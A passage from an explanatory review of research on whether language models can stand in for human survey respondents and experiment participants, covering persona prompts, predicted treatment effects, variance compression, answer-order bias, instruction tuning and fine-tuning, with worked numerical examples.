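GPT-4o's revisions were 80 percent longer and easier to read by the standard formula. Its style was also more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier for the software to learn. People often did the minimum needed to satisfy the instructions. The last row may add little, because longer texts repeat more words regardless of who writes them.

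The simulation was partly right. In it, GPT-4o's ordinary summaries needed little revision for managers, and people also rated these summaries as more suitable for managers than for children, by about 23 points out of 100.

The human results in this comparison are weak evidence. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. A less strict filter gave similar conclusions, but the three remaining groups had only 8 to 13 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. People and GPT-4o also received different instructions. People were told not to take too long over each summary, and their description of the children's programme asked for an open question, but GPT-4o's did not.

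The simulation may have affected the study meant to check it. Gröner and Chiou gave people ten summaries instead of 20 because the simulated results had levelled off early. If people's styles are less consistent than GPT-4o's, software would probably need more examples to learn them, and ten may have been too few.

### Telling a model to know less

Researchers can ask a model to leave out what a persona wouldn't know. Bisbee and colleagues did this in their study of political feelings by including the instruction "Use only knowledge about politics that they would have" in their prompt. *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* reports that the instruction helped stop ChatGPT from refusing to answer. Their results can't show whether it also limited the model's knowledge, because a question about how warmly someone feels towards a group has no correct answer.

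Simulated children provide better evidence. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate* (Milička et al., 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,296 children aged one to six. The tasks tested whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief, for instance about where a toy is. Older simulated children answered correctly more often, roughly as real children do. GPT-4 followed the human pattern more closely than GPT-3.5, but it was still too accurate with some prompts.

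So a model can give wrong answers to match the person it is simulating, sometimes at about the right rate. But children are a favourable case, because psychologists have written at length about the age at which children pass these tests. Much less text describes which facts about bank charges or blood pressure an adult who left school at 16 is likely to get wrong.

A detailed persona can also lead a model to express uncertainty. Hazra and colleagues' generated personas included a 63-year-old Japanese maker of tatami mats who left school at fifteen. In a survey about misinformation, the model answered "Not sure" as this persona to questions about AI-generated content. It drew on his trade ("If you make a better saw, more cutting gets done") to answer a later question on whether AI increases the amount of false information online.

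This seems believable for a craftsman. But the model's answer also distinguished the later question, about the overall effect, from the earlier ones, about personal experience. A survey designer would notice that distinction, but many respondents would miss it. The model limited the persona's knowledge of AI but not his skill at answering surveys. No real mat maker took part, so it is impossible to say which part of the portrayal was more accurate.

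Hazra and colleagues avoid this problem by using simulated participants only to find faults in a draft questionnaire. In one example, they asked personas how often they had seen AI-generated content in the past month. Personas unfamiliar with AI answered "Rarely" because they doubted they would recognise such content, while those familiar with AI answered "Often" because they thought they would. The question therefore mixes up how much AI content people see with how much they notice. A researcher can spot and fix this ambiguity even if no real person reasons quite like either persona.

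A simulation of what people know has to reproduce which questions they get wrong, as well as how many. A model instructed to get five of Pew's nine digital knowledge questions right would match the human median, but it could miss the question about cookies, which most people can answer, and correctly answer the one about two-factor authentication, which most people can't. The researcher could correct this by telling the model what share of each educational group knows each fact. But those shares have to come from a survey of people, and they are usually what the study was meant to find out.

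## Experiments repeated with simulated participants

Researchers run experiments to find out what changes people's answers or behaviour. For example, they might randomly assign some participants to see a message, then compare their average answer with that of a *control group* that did not see it. The difference is the *treatment effect*.

A model could predict poll results badly but experimental results well. If it overstates support for a policy by 10 points in both the treatment and control groups, the error disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a message raises real support from 50 to 53 percent, and a model estimates 52 percent without the message and 51 percent with it. Both estimates are within 2 points, which would be good for a poll, but the model wrongly predicts that the message reduces support.

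### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence for simulated experiments comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 American survey experiments that together measured 469 treatment effects in 119,330 participants. Every experiment used a nationally representative sample, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans in each condition, then compared the answers across conditions.

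The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *AI Forecasting*, an earlier working paper on a slightly different set of 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts of the same results. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes in an article on the study that combining the two was more accurate than using either alone, so GPT-4 and the human forecasters must have made partly different mistakes.

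GPT-4's training data might have included descriptions of some of the experiments. But the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online before its training cutoff. This makes the result much stronger evidence than a match with an old poll or election.

GPT-4 was less accurate about the size of the effects. According to Bickley, it predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones, an error that correlation doesn't detect. The error doesn't matter to a charity that only wants to know which of ten messages works best, but a researcher who relied on the predictions to plan an experiment would recruit only a quarter of the people needed to detect the real effect.

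Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 *megastudies*, large experiments that each compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason is that a model can achieve a higher correlation across many separate experiments by recognising topics on which people change their minds easily. That helps less when all the treatments in a study are meant to change the same thing.

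### Psychology experiments and false alarms

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychological experiments from leading social science journals. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the *main effects*, which are the average effects of a treatment. It reproduced only 47 percent of the *interaction effects*, in which the effect of a treatment depends on another factor, as when an apology calms customers only if the company also offers a refund.

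Interactions are harder to measure in people too. If an experiment divides its participants evenly, the margin of error is twice as large for an interaction as for a main effect. Some of the original interactions may have been flukes, and a good simulation shouldn't reproduce those.

The published version of the study covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The three models reproduced between 73 and 81 percent of the main effects, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

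The models also often produced significant effects when the original experiments had found none in people. GPT-4 did so in 71.6 percent of these cases, and the range across the three models was 68 to 83 percent. Suppose a researcher uses GPT-4 to test 100 ideas, of which 50 are right. At GPT-4's rates, about 38 of the right ideas and 36 of the wrong ones would appear to work. A significant result in a simulation is therefore very weak evidence that an effect exists. The actual rate of false alarms may be somewhat lower, because some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect.

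GPT-4's effects were also too large. Only 19 percent of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were above the range of plausible values from the original study. Published effects already tend to be exaggerated because journals favour significant results, so this comparison probably understates how much GPT-4 exaggerates the true effects.

### How compressed answers inflate an effect

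Li, one of the study's authors, suggests that human experiments are noisy because people have many other things on their minds, while a model stays essentially the same each time researchers call it. The simulated answers therefore differ more between groups and less within them than human answers do.

The second of these is enough to inflate a *standardised effect*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Researchers use it to compare experiments that use different scales. In an invented example, a message raises trust in doctors by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and the simulation gets both averages exactly right.

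| | People | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average without the message | 50 | 50 |
| Average with the message | 55 | 55 |
| Standard deviation | 25 | 10 |
| Standardised effect | 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 |
| *t* statistic, 100 participants per group | 1.41 | 3.54 |

The standardised effect is two and a half times too large, although the model made no error about the message. This inflation can also create false alarms, as the last row shows. The *t* statistic is the standardised effect multiplied by √(*n*/2), where *n* is the number of participants in each group, and a result usually counts as significant if *t* is above about 2. The same 5-point difference is significant in the simulation but not in the human experiment.

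Researchers who know the human standard deviation can avoid this by dividing both differences by it. That won't help if the model also exaggerates the difference itself.

### Experiments about race and gender

Models were much worse at reproducing experiments that touched on race or gender, Tsinghua University reports. They tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when Cui and colleagues told them to ignore social norms. Li attributes this to safeguards that companies build in. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) found a similar weakness in a study of 276 experiments on real-world behaviour. Their system predicted the results with 78 percent accuracy overall but did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

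Suppose researchers want to know whether landlords reply less often to applicants whose names are common among Black Americans. If a model simulating the landlords always treats applicants equally, the researchers will find no difference in reply rates and may conclude that there is no discrimination. This could happen even if the model simulated Black and White participants equally well, because it would still be wrong about how landlords treat Black applicants.

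### A game about asking for money

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested how models reason about another player. In the game it used, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

Asking for 20 is safe. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The typical choice among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17, which takes three steps of this reasoning.

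Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each in early 2024. Apart from GPT-3.5, whose answers were more spread out than people's, the more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20. Giving the models personas based on 143 real Americans didn't make their answers more varied or more like people's. In factual quizzes, models can be too accurate to resemble people, but here they took fewer steps of reasoning than people did. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulation by assuming that the model always outperforms the person it simulates.

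The models also did not reproduce a treatment effect. In one variant of the game, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This rule made people more likely to ask for 19, but the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change.

Gao and colleagues suspected that models do better in more famous games because they have memorized them. When asked to recite the instructions for the "beauty contest", a well-known game that tests the same kind of reasoning, the models succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time, but they almost always failed to recite those for the shekel game. GPT-4o, a later model, did match the human choices after the researchers trained it on the original players' answers, but those answers contained the result it was supposed to predict.

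GPT-4 predicted the results of some survey experiments before anyone had published them, so memory of published results can't explain every success. The models Gao and colleagues tested are also old. Newer ones are much better at reasoning and may take more than three steps of reasoning, but that would not necessarily make their choices more like people's.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

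A company that wants to simulate customers' reactions to a new advertising campaign has no real treatment effect to compare the results with. It might instead check that the simulated customers answer ordinary questions realistically and assume that their reactions to the campaign will be realistic too.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this assumption using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging climate action. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and effort in a task that got trees planted. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions fitted to human answers.

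| Average error, in points out of 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers but made errors about twice as large when predicting effects.

The prompt that gave the most realistic answers included the answers of six similar real people. But it led to larger errors in treatment effects than the basic prompt in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions about the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 points with the basic prompt to 44.2.

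Li and Ji also found that effects were not noticeably more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic. The correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the experiment had only about 80 people per country and condition. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect prediction would appear to miss the effect in a typical country by about 3 points. That much noise would hide a moderate relationship and make the models' disadvantage against the regressions look smaller than it was.

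The models were worst at predicting behaviour. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort in the tree-planting task was just 0.11 in people, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.75 when the model was prompted to reason from values to actions. The models seem to have predicted people's actions from their beliefs, though many people who worry about the climate do little about it. All three models are small and cheap, so larger ones may do better.

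### Forecasts without simulated participants

A researcher who only needs the treatment effect can ask a model to predict it directly. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) did this for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

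In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested much newer models on the registered plans of economics studies. GPT-6 Astra predicted 862 effects from 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers.

GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were also close to the right size. When one forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher than another, the real effect was on average 0.086 higher, a far smaller exaggeration than the doubling in Ashokkumar and colleagues' simulations. The improvement could come from the newer model, the direct question or the different set of studies. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have the same model forecast and simulate the same experiments.

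Training on human experiments can improve simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions were 36 percent more aligned with human answers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* focuses on adding model predictions to human data instead of replacing it.

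### Effects on owners, renters and other groups

The evidence is weaker on whether models can predict how a treatment affects particular groups. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, though Bickley reports that it was somewhat more accurate in their study for White and Republican participants. The result for Republicans is surprising because several opinion studies found larger errors for them. A model that is less accurate about a group's opinions may still be more accurate about how a message changes them.

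Most American samples include far fewer Black than White participants, so unless researchers adjusted for random error, it would lower the correlation for Black participants even if the model were perfect.

High accuracy within every group also doesn't show that a model can predict how the groups differ. If most messages affect Black and White people about equally, a model that made the same predictions for both groups would be accurate for both. Its predictions would fail only when the effects differed, which is when a researcher would most need separate predictions.

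In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 843 Americans who had rated their support for a proposed affordable housing development on a four-point scale. Each person rated the development at two distances from home, 2 miles and an eighth of a mile, in random order. The researchers gave the same questions to eight *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Each model completed about 720 surveys, answering as personas that combined three party identities with three housing situations (renting, paying a mortgage and owning outright).

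People's support fell by 0.465 points when the development was close to home, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among owners than among renters. A negative number in the table's last column means that owners reacted more strongly than renters against the nearby development.

| | Change in support when nearby | Owners' change minus renters' |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.465 | −0.285 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.644 | −0.242 |
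| Phi-4 14B | −0.271 | −0.150 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.867 | −0.050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.964 | −0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.211 | +0.133 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.029 | +0.044 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.031 | +0.008 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.171 | −0.069 |

Five of the eight models correctly predicted a clear fall in support, although the fall Llama predicted was 2.6 times too large. Only Qwen 2.5 14B came close to predicting the difference between owners and renters. With eight models, one might match partly by luck, and a city planner without the human results could not have known which one to trust.

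Even the best model's match hid large errors within the parties.

| Owners' change minus renters' | People | Qwen 2.5 14B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 | +0.013 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 | +0.291 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 | −0.174 |
| Average | −0.285 | −0.242 | +0.043 |

A planner who relied on Qwen's simulation would wrongly expect Republican owners and renters to react almost identically. Qwen also exaggerated the difference between owners and renters among independents, and the two errors partly cancel out in the average. The evidence of an error is weaker for independents because the human sample included only 203 of them. A rough calculation from the study's confidence intervals suggests that chance could account for a gap of 0.174.

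Qwen's answers also depended on question order. The difference between owners and renters was about −0.06 when the nearby development came first and −0.43 when the distant one did. The order had no significant effect among people.

Variance compression was severe in this experiment. Within a typical group with the same party and housing situation, the variance of Qwen's answers was a tenth of the human variance, so their standard deviation was a little under a third of the human one. Even if Qwen had predicted the right change in support for such a group, the standardised effect would have been about three times too large. For Phi-4, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, at least half the combinations of group and question had no variation, so a researcher couldn't calculate a standardised effect for those combinations.

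These models are small, and much larger ones might reproduce the differences better. Cai and colleagues also didn't compare people by income or race. Renters are poorer than owners on average, but a model could wrongly predict how renters react to new housing and still correctly predict how poor people react to, say, a letter about a benefit. To test the prediction about the letter, researchers would have to send it to enough poor people to measure its effect on them separately.

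## Tests of what causes the errors

Comparing simulated answers with human ones shows how large an error is, but not what caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the procedure, such as the model, its training or the prompt, and see whether the error changes. The lack of variety in simulated answers is the easiest failure to explain, because part of it follows from arithmetic.

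### Why best guesses vary too little

The variance of people's answers is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average variance within personas + variance between persona averages

A persona here means everyone who fits the same description, such as white women in their forties with a degree. The first part is how much these women disagree with each other, and the second is how much their average answer differs from the averages of other personas.

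Suppose human answers on a five-point scale have a variance of 1.2, and demographics explain 15 percent of it. The variance between personas is then 0.18 and the variance within them is 1.02. If a model always gives the average answer for a persona, the variance within personas disappears. The standard deviation falls from 1.10 to 0.42, which is 39 percent of the real one, even though every group's average is correct.

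The ratio of standard deviations is the square root of the share of variance that the persona explains (√0.15 = 0.39). For best guesses to reach a ratio of 0.8, the persona would have to explain 64 percent of the variance. This is one reason to expect gains from interviews, which contain much more information about a person than a list of traits does.

A model could avoid uniform answers by drawing each answer at random from the right distribution for the persona, but it would then predict fewer individuals' answers correctly. Adjusting a simulation to predict more individuals correctly therefore makes its answers more uniform. Li (2025) suggests a similar cause, the "accuracy-optimization hypothesis", for the uniform answers that GPT-4 and three Llama models gave about abortion and unauthorised immigration.

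If this explanation is correct, ordinary statistical models should lose variety too. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a 2024 telephone survey of Taiwanese voters. They gave three language models each respondent's demographic traits and answers to 28 questions, and had them predict the answers to 14 others. They also trained two statistical models on other respondents. The first was a logistic regression that used only demographics. The second was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and it also used the 28 answers.

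| | Answers predicted correctly | Standard deviation relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

All five lost variety, and the regression lost the most. Its 0.38 is close to the 0.39 in the example partly by luck, because the regression picks the most likely answer instead of the average one.

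Ku and colleagues conclude that language models can preserve variety better than a supervised model does. This is true of two of the three language models, but more variety isn't always more realistic. A program that drew everyone's answers at random from the national results would have a ratio of about 1 without using any information about individuals. The prompts in this study also included the overall distribution of answers to each question, which a researcher with a new question wouldn't have. The ratios also differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. The language models' ratios were between 0.32 and 0.46 on whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good, while gpt-oss's answers on Taiwanese independence varied more than people's.

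Best guesses can't fully explain the lack of variety, because it also appears when researchers use the model's probabilities. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers to the same question from the same demographic group would match. In the earlier five-point example, two answers from the model would match 66 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for two random people, a ratio of 2.5. Across three large surveys, three of the four small models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level.

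Most of these models understated disagreement within a group, even though the tests allowed them to show it. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found a related pattern, in which reading answers directly from a model pushed moderately popular options towards zero and inflated the most salient ones. The understatement therefore comes partly from how researchers collect answers and partly from the models themselves.

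### Who writes the text

Another possible cause is that some people write much more of the internet than others. A base model would then reflect the people who write online, and an instruction-tuned model would also reflect the workers paid to rate its answers. *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes, describes these workers as liberal, educated, high-income and non-religious. This would explain why Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's base models best matched poorer Americans, while two of its tuned models best matched richer ones.

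There is no obvious reason why people on low incomes would have written most of the internet, which weakens the first half of this explanation. More importantly, Santurkar and colleagues compared models that were already trained and did not vary the training text. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on text by different groups, then check which group's answers each model matched.

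The same gap affects the theory that models misportray groups because they learn from text about a group as well as text by its members. Identity-coded names moved some simulated answers closer to those of group members, which is indirect evidence for this theory. Both theories are plausible, but the evidence for the first is weaker than it looked in 2023 because the apparent match with poorer people has a simpler explanation.

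### The letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 language models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. They used the same method as Santurkar and colleagues, listing the answers in the prompt as A, B, C and so on and recording the probability each model gave to each letter.

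They then changed the order of the answers. A model that understood the question would give "female" the same probability whether it was option A or B. But all the models had a substantial bias towards the letter A, and the smaller ones chose it almost regardless of the question. On the question about sex, GPT-2 would seem to represent a population with far too many men or far too many women, depending on the order of the answers. People also tend to favour the first option on a list, but the models favoured "A" even when it wasn't first.

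To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the answer choices. The base models' answers then became almost perfectly even, whatever the question. For example, most Americans say they haven't given birth in the past year, but the base models split about equally between yes and no. A model that ignores the question and always picks "A" would also score exactly 50 percent, because each answer is option A half the time, so the even split doesn't show that the models weighed both answers.

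Instruction-tuned models spread their answers less evenly across the options, but those answers were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, yet its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This affects claims about whose views a model reflects, because a model that always splits its answers evenly will seem to represent the most divided groups best, though it has learned nothing about them.

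Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Among income groups, people on low incomes gave the most evenly spread answers, and base models matched them best. People aged 65 and over gave the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and widowed people gave the least evenly spread of any marital status. Both were among the groups that models matched worst. The shift of tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could be an artefact of the same biases.

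The study is strong evidence against reading a model's opinions from the probabilities of answer letters. It is weaker evidence about simulated participants, because the models received no persona. The method also puts tuned models at a disadvantage, and several of the 43 models were very small even by 2023 standards. Researchers who use multiple-choice prompts can at least check for the problem easily by shuffling the options.

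### Larger models and instruction tuning

To compare models fairly, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 of them the same tasks. Each model had to predict how a described group's answers would be distributed. The tasks drew on 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries, covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and factual quizzes.

The score compares a model with a program that splits its prediction evenly between the options:

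score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ even split's distance from people)

The distances are total variation distances, and the benchmark averages the second distance over each dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an even split scores about 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. On a typical question where 90 percent of people agree with a statement, that score is roughly equivalent to predicting that 66 percent agree. Ten of the models scored below 0, so assuming an even split would have been more accurate than using their predictions.

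Larger models scored higher, and within a family of models, each doubling in size added about the same number of points. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Claude's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering, and OpenAI o4-mini's score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort.

Claude scored 67 on a set of Pew opinion questions but below zero on one of the two sets of moral dilemmas. Pew publishes its results, so familiarity with them may explain part of the higher score. The strongest models in December 2026 are much more capable than any tested in *SimBench* and would probably score higher, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

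The benchmark is more informative about instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by how divided people were, measured by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, that is a split of about 76 to 24, so tuning would tend to lower scores on many of the questions that pollsters care about.

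The formula for the tuned model that scores best in training, which Skobelev and colleagues discuss, shows how this can happen:

tuned probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The reward measures how much raters like an answer, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model splits 60–40 between two answers, raters slightly prefer the first, giving it a reward 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. Tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer by e², or about 7.4, and the split becomes 92–8. Raters also tend to prefer text that was already likely under the base model, so tuning often favours the answer that was already ahead.

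Hu and colleagues separated the two effects statistically and found that tuning helped overall. It added 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and took away 1.7 points by making answers less varied.

This comparison changed the method along with the model, because the researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The base models may also have done better on divided questions without understanding much about disagreement. An even split is nearly right when people are evenly divided, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that base models give a nearly even split on everything. The best base model in *SimBench* scored only 15.9.

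In their Taiwanese study, Ku and colleagues tested a narrower kind of tuning, safety training, by comparing each of three models with a version from which they had removed it. If safety training caused variance compression, removing it should have made all three models' answers more varied.

| | Correct answers, before and after removal | Relative standard deviation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
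| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% → 45.2% | 0.85 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% → 52.0% | 0.84 → 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% → 45.4% | 0.67 → 0.45 |

Only gpt-oss's answers became more varied, and they also became less accurate. The results don't contradict *SimBench*, because removing a model's tendency to refuse requests leaves the rest of its instruction tuning in place. But they are a good reason to doubt that safety training generally causes uniform answers.

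When tuning suppresses minority opinions, so that a model portrays every group as nearly unanimous, the model is least accurate about the groups whose members disagree most. Those groups may be rich or poor, and they aren't necessarily minorities.

*SimBench* includes tests by group, but the results are inconclusive. The five strongest models' scores fell by an average of 4.5 points when the models predicted the answers of a particular income group instead of the whole population, and by 2.6 points for education groups. The largest drop, 9.9 points, was for groups defined by how religious people are. Each figure combines different groups, such as rich and poor, so it doesn't show which the models predicted less accurately. *SimBench* also selected the questions on which groups differed most, and it reports no figure for race.

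### Why more simulated people don't remove bias

The error in a survey estimate has a part that depends on the sample size and a part that doesn't:

average squared error = bias² + variance ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of people, and the bias is the error that would remain in an infinitely large sample. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of this sum, for a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly divided.

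| Sample size | No bias | 6-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the pattern in the last column in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*. They tested 11 models on party preference, immigration, religion and social media reactions to the collapse of a Chinese coffee company's shares. The error stopped falling after about 50 to 100 simulated people. When the researchers sampled the real answers instead, the error kept falling towards zero.

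The comparison makes human surveys look slightly more accurate than they are, because the human samples came from the same people whose answers the researchers were trying to match, so they had no bias. Real surveys miss people who don't respond, and a larger sample doesn't fix that bias either. But the result fits Verasight's finding that thousands of extra simulated respondents barely reduced the error.

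Adding information about each person is more useful, but Wang and colleagues found that it can improve individual predictions while making the overall result less accurate. Individual and overall accuracy moved in opposite directions in 26 percent of the steps they examined. In one case, they raised the share of available traits in the prompt from 12.5 to 25 percent. A large Qwen model then predicted more people's views on immigration correctly, but the share of simulated people who called its effects "quite good" rose from 35 to 44 percent, when the true share was 31 percent. "Quite good" was a common answer, so a model that chooses it more often can get more individuals right while moving the total further from the true share.

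The choice of traits also mattered more than the number. A random half of the traits contained a little under half of the useful information about people's answers, while a half chosen to favour the most informative traits contained about 80 percent or more. But the researchers needed people's real answers to identify the most informative traits.

### Richer prompts and training on survey answers

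*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) had models predict people's incomes and how much money they would want for giving up various goods. Changing the temperature or the style of prompt improved accuracy only marginally. Supplying more information about each person improved it significantly, and so did *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on examples of the task. Accuracy still varied between demographic groups.

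*LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) describes a study in which University of Florida researchers used language models to fill in missing answers to a hurricane preparedness survey of 946 Florida residents. The best version drew on a psychological theory and on related answers. Its typical error was about 4 percent smaller than that of the best ordinary method, and its errors almost cancelled out overall. Yet every version predicted answers that were too low for people with several vulnerabilities, who may be the people emergency planners most need to know about.

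The best evidence for fine-tuning comes from Skobelev and colleagues, who trained their four small models on real answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio of matching answers was within 10 percent of the human level for every model and survey. Each example was one person's answer to one question, so 100 people answering 30 questions each would supply enough.

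Fine-tuning on too few examples can make a model's answers less varied. Qwen3.5-2B's answers initially varied about as much as people's, but early in its training on the General Social Survey, two of its answers became 2.2 times as likely to match as two people's answers. A researcher who fine-tuned a model on a small pilot survey might make it worse without noticing.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that a model that predicts the distribution of human answers well enough must have about the right amount of variety. The difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much worse the model predicts human answers than the true distribution would. But a model can have the right amount of variety and still get people's opinions wrong. If 60 percent of people support a policy and a model predicts 40 percent,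 two people's answers match 52 percent of the time, and so do two of the model's answers.

The study defined its demographic groups partly by education and, in some surveys, race, but its main results are medians over thousands of combinations of group and question. A median can be close to 1 while the ratios for Black or less educated people are far from it. The researchers also left out combinations with fewer than 60 respondents, which removed the smallest groups. Fine-tuning may have helped with poorer and minority respondents, but the main results don't show whether it did.

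It may not be the best use of human answers either. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2026) found that researchers with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them to estimate and remove the simulation's error, a step called *rectification*.

### Rating written answers

A method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive is meant to restore variety to the ratings without any training. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) first asked models to act as customers and rate personal care products from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most real customers had answered 4 or 5. The researchers then let the models reply in words and turned the replies into ratings by comparing them with reference statements.

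GPT-4o's match with the human ratings rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88 with the new method, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means identical distributions. This is strong evidence that asking the model for a number causes much of the error on such questions.

Some of the new variety, though, comes from converting the replies into ratings. The method turns each reply into probabilities for several ratings, so "I'd probably buy it" counts partly as a 4 and partly as a 5, and even identical replies would produce a spread of ratings.

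Checking only the distribution of ratings can lead a company to choose the worse simulation. When Maier and colleagues removed all demographic information from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the match with the distribution of human ratings was 0.91, as good as any result with personas. But the simulated customers became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones. The correlation with the human ranking fell from 92 percent of the highest achievable value to 50 percent.

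The researchers all worked for PyMC Labs or Colgate-Palmolive, which have an interest in the method's success. They adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys they used to test the method, and they acknowledge that it might perform worse on others. Without a test on new surveys, 0.88 probably overstates how well the method works.

In the comparison by income, simulated customers with money problems were less keen to buy, as real ones were, although GPT-4o reacted too strongly to one description of being in financial "danger". The results for ethnic groups were inconsistent and came from only the nine surveys that recorded ethnicity. The main comparison between direct ratings and written replies covers all customers together, so it doesn't show whether the new method reduced errors for poorer or minority customers.

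### Making a model forget

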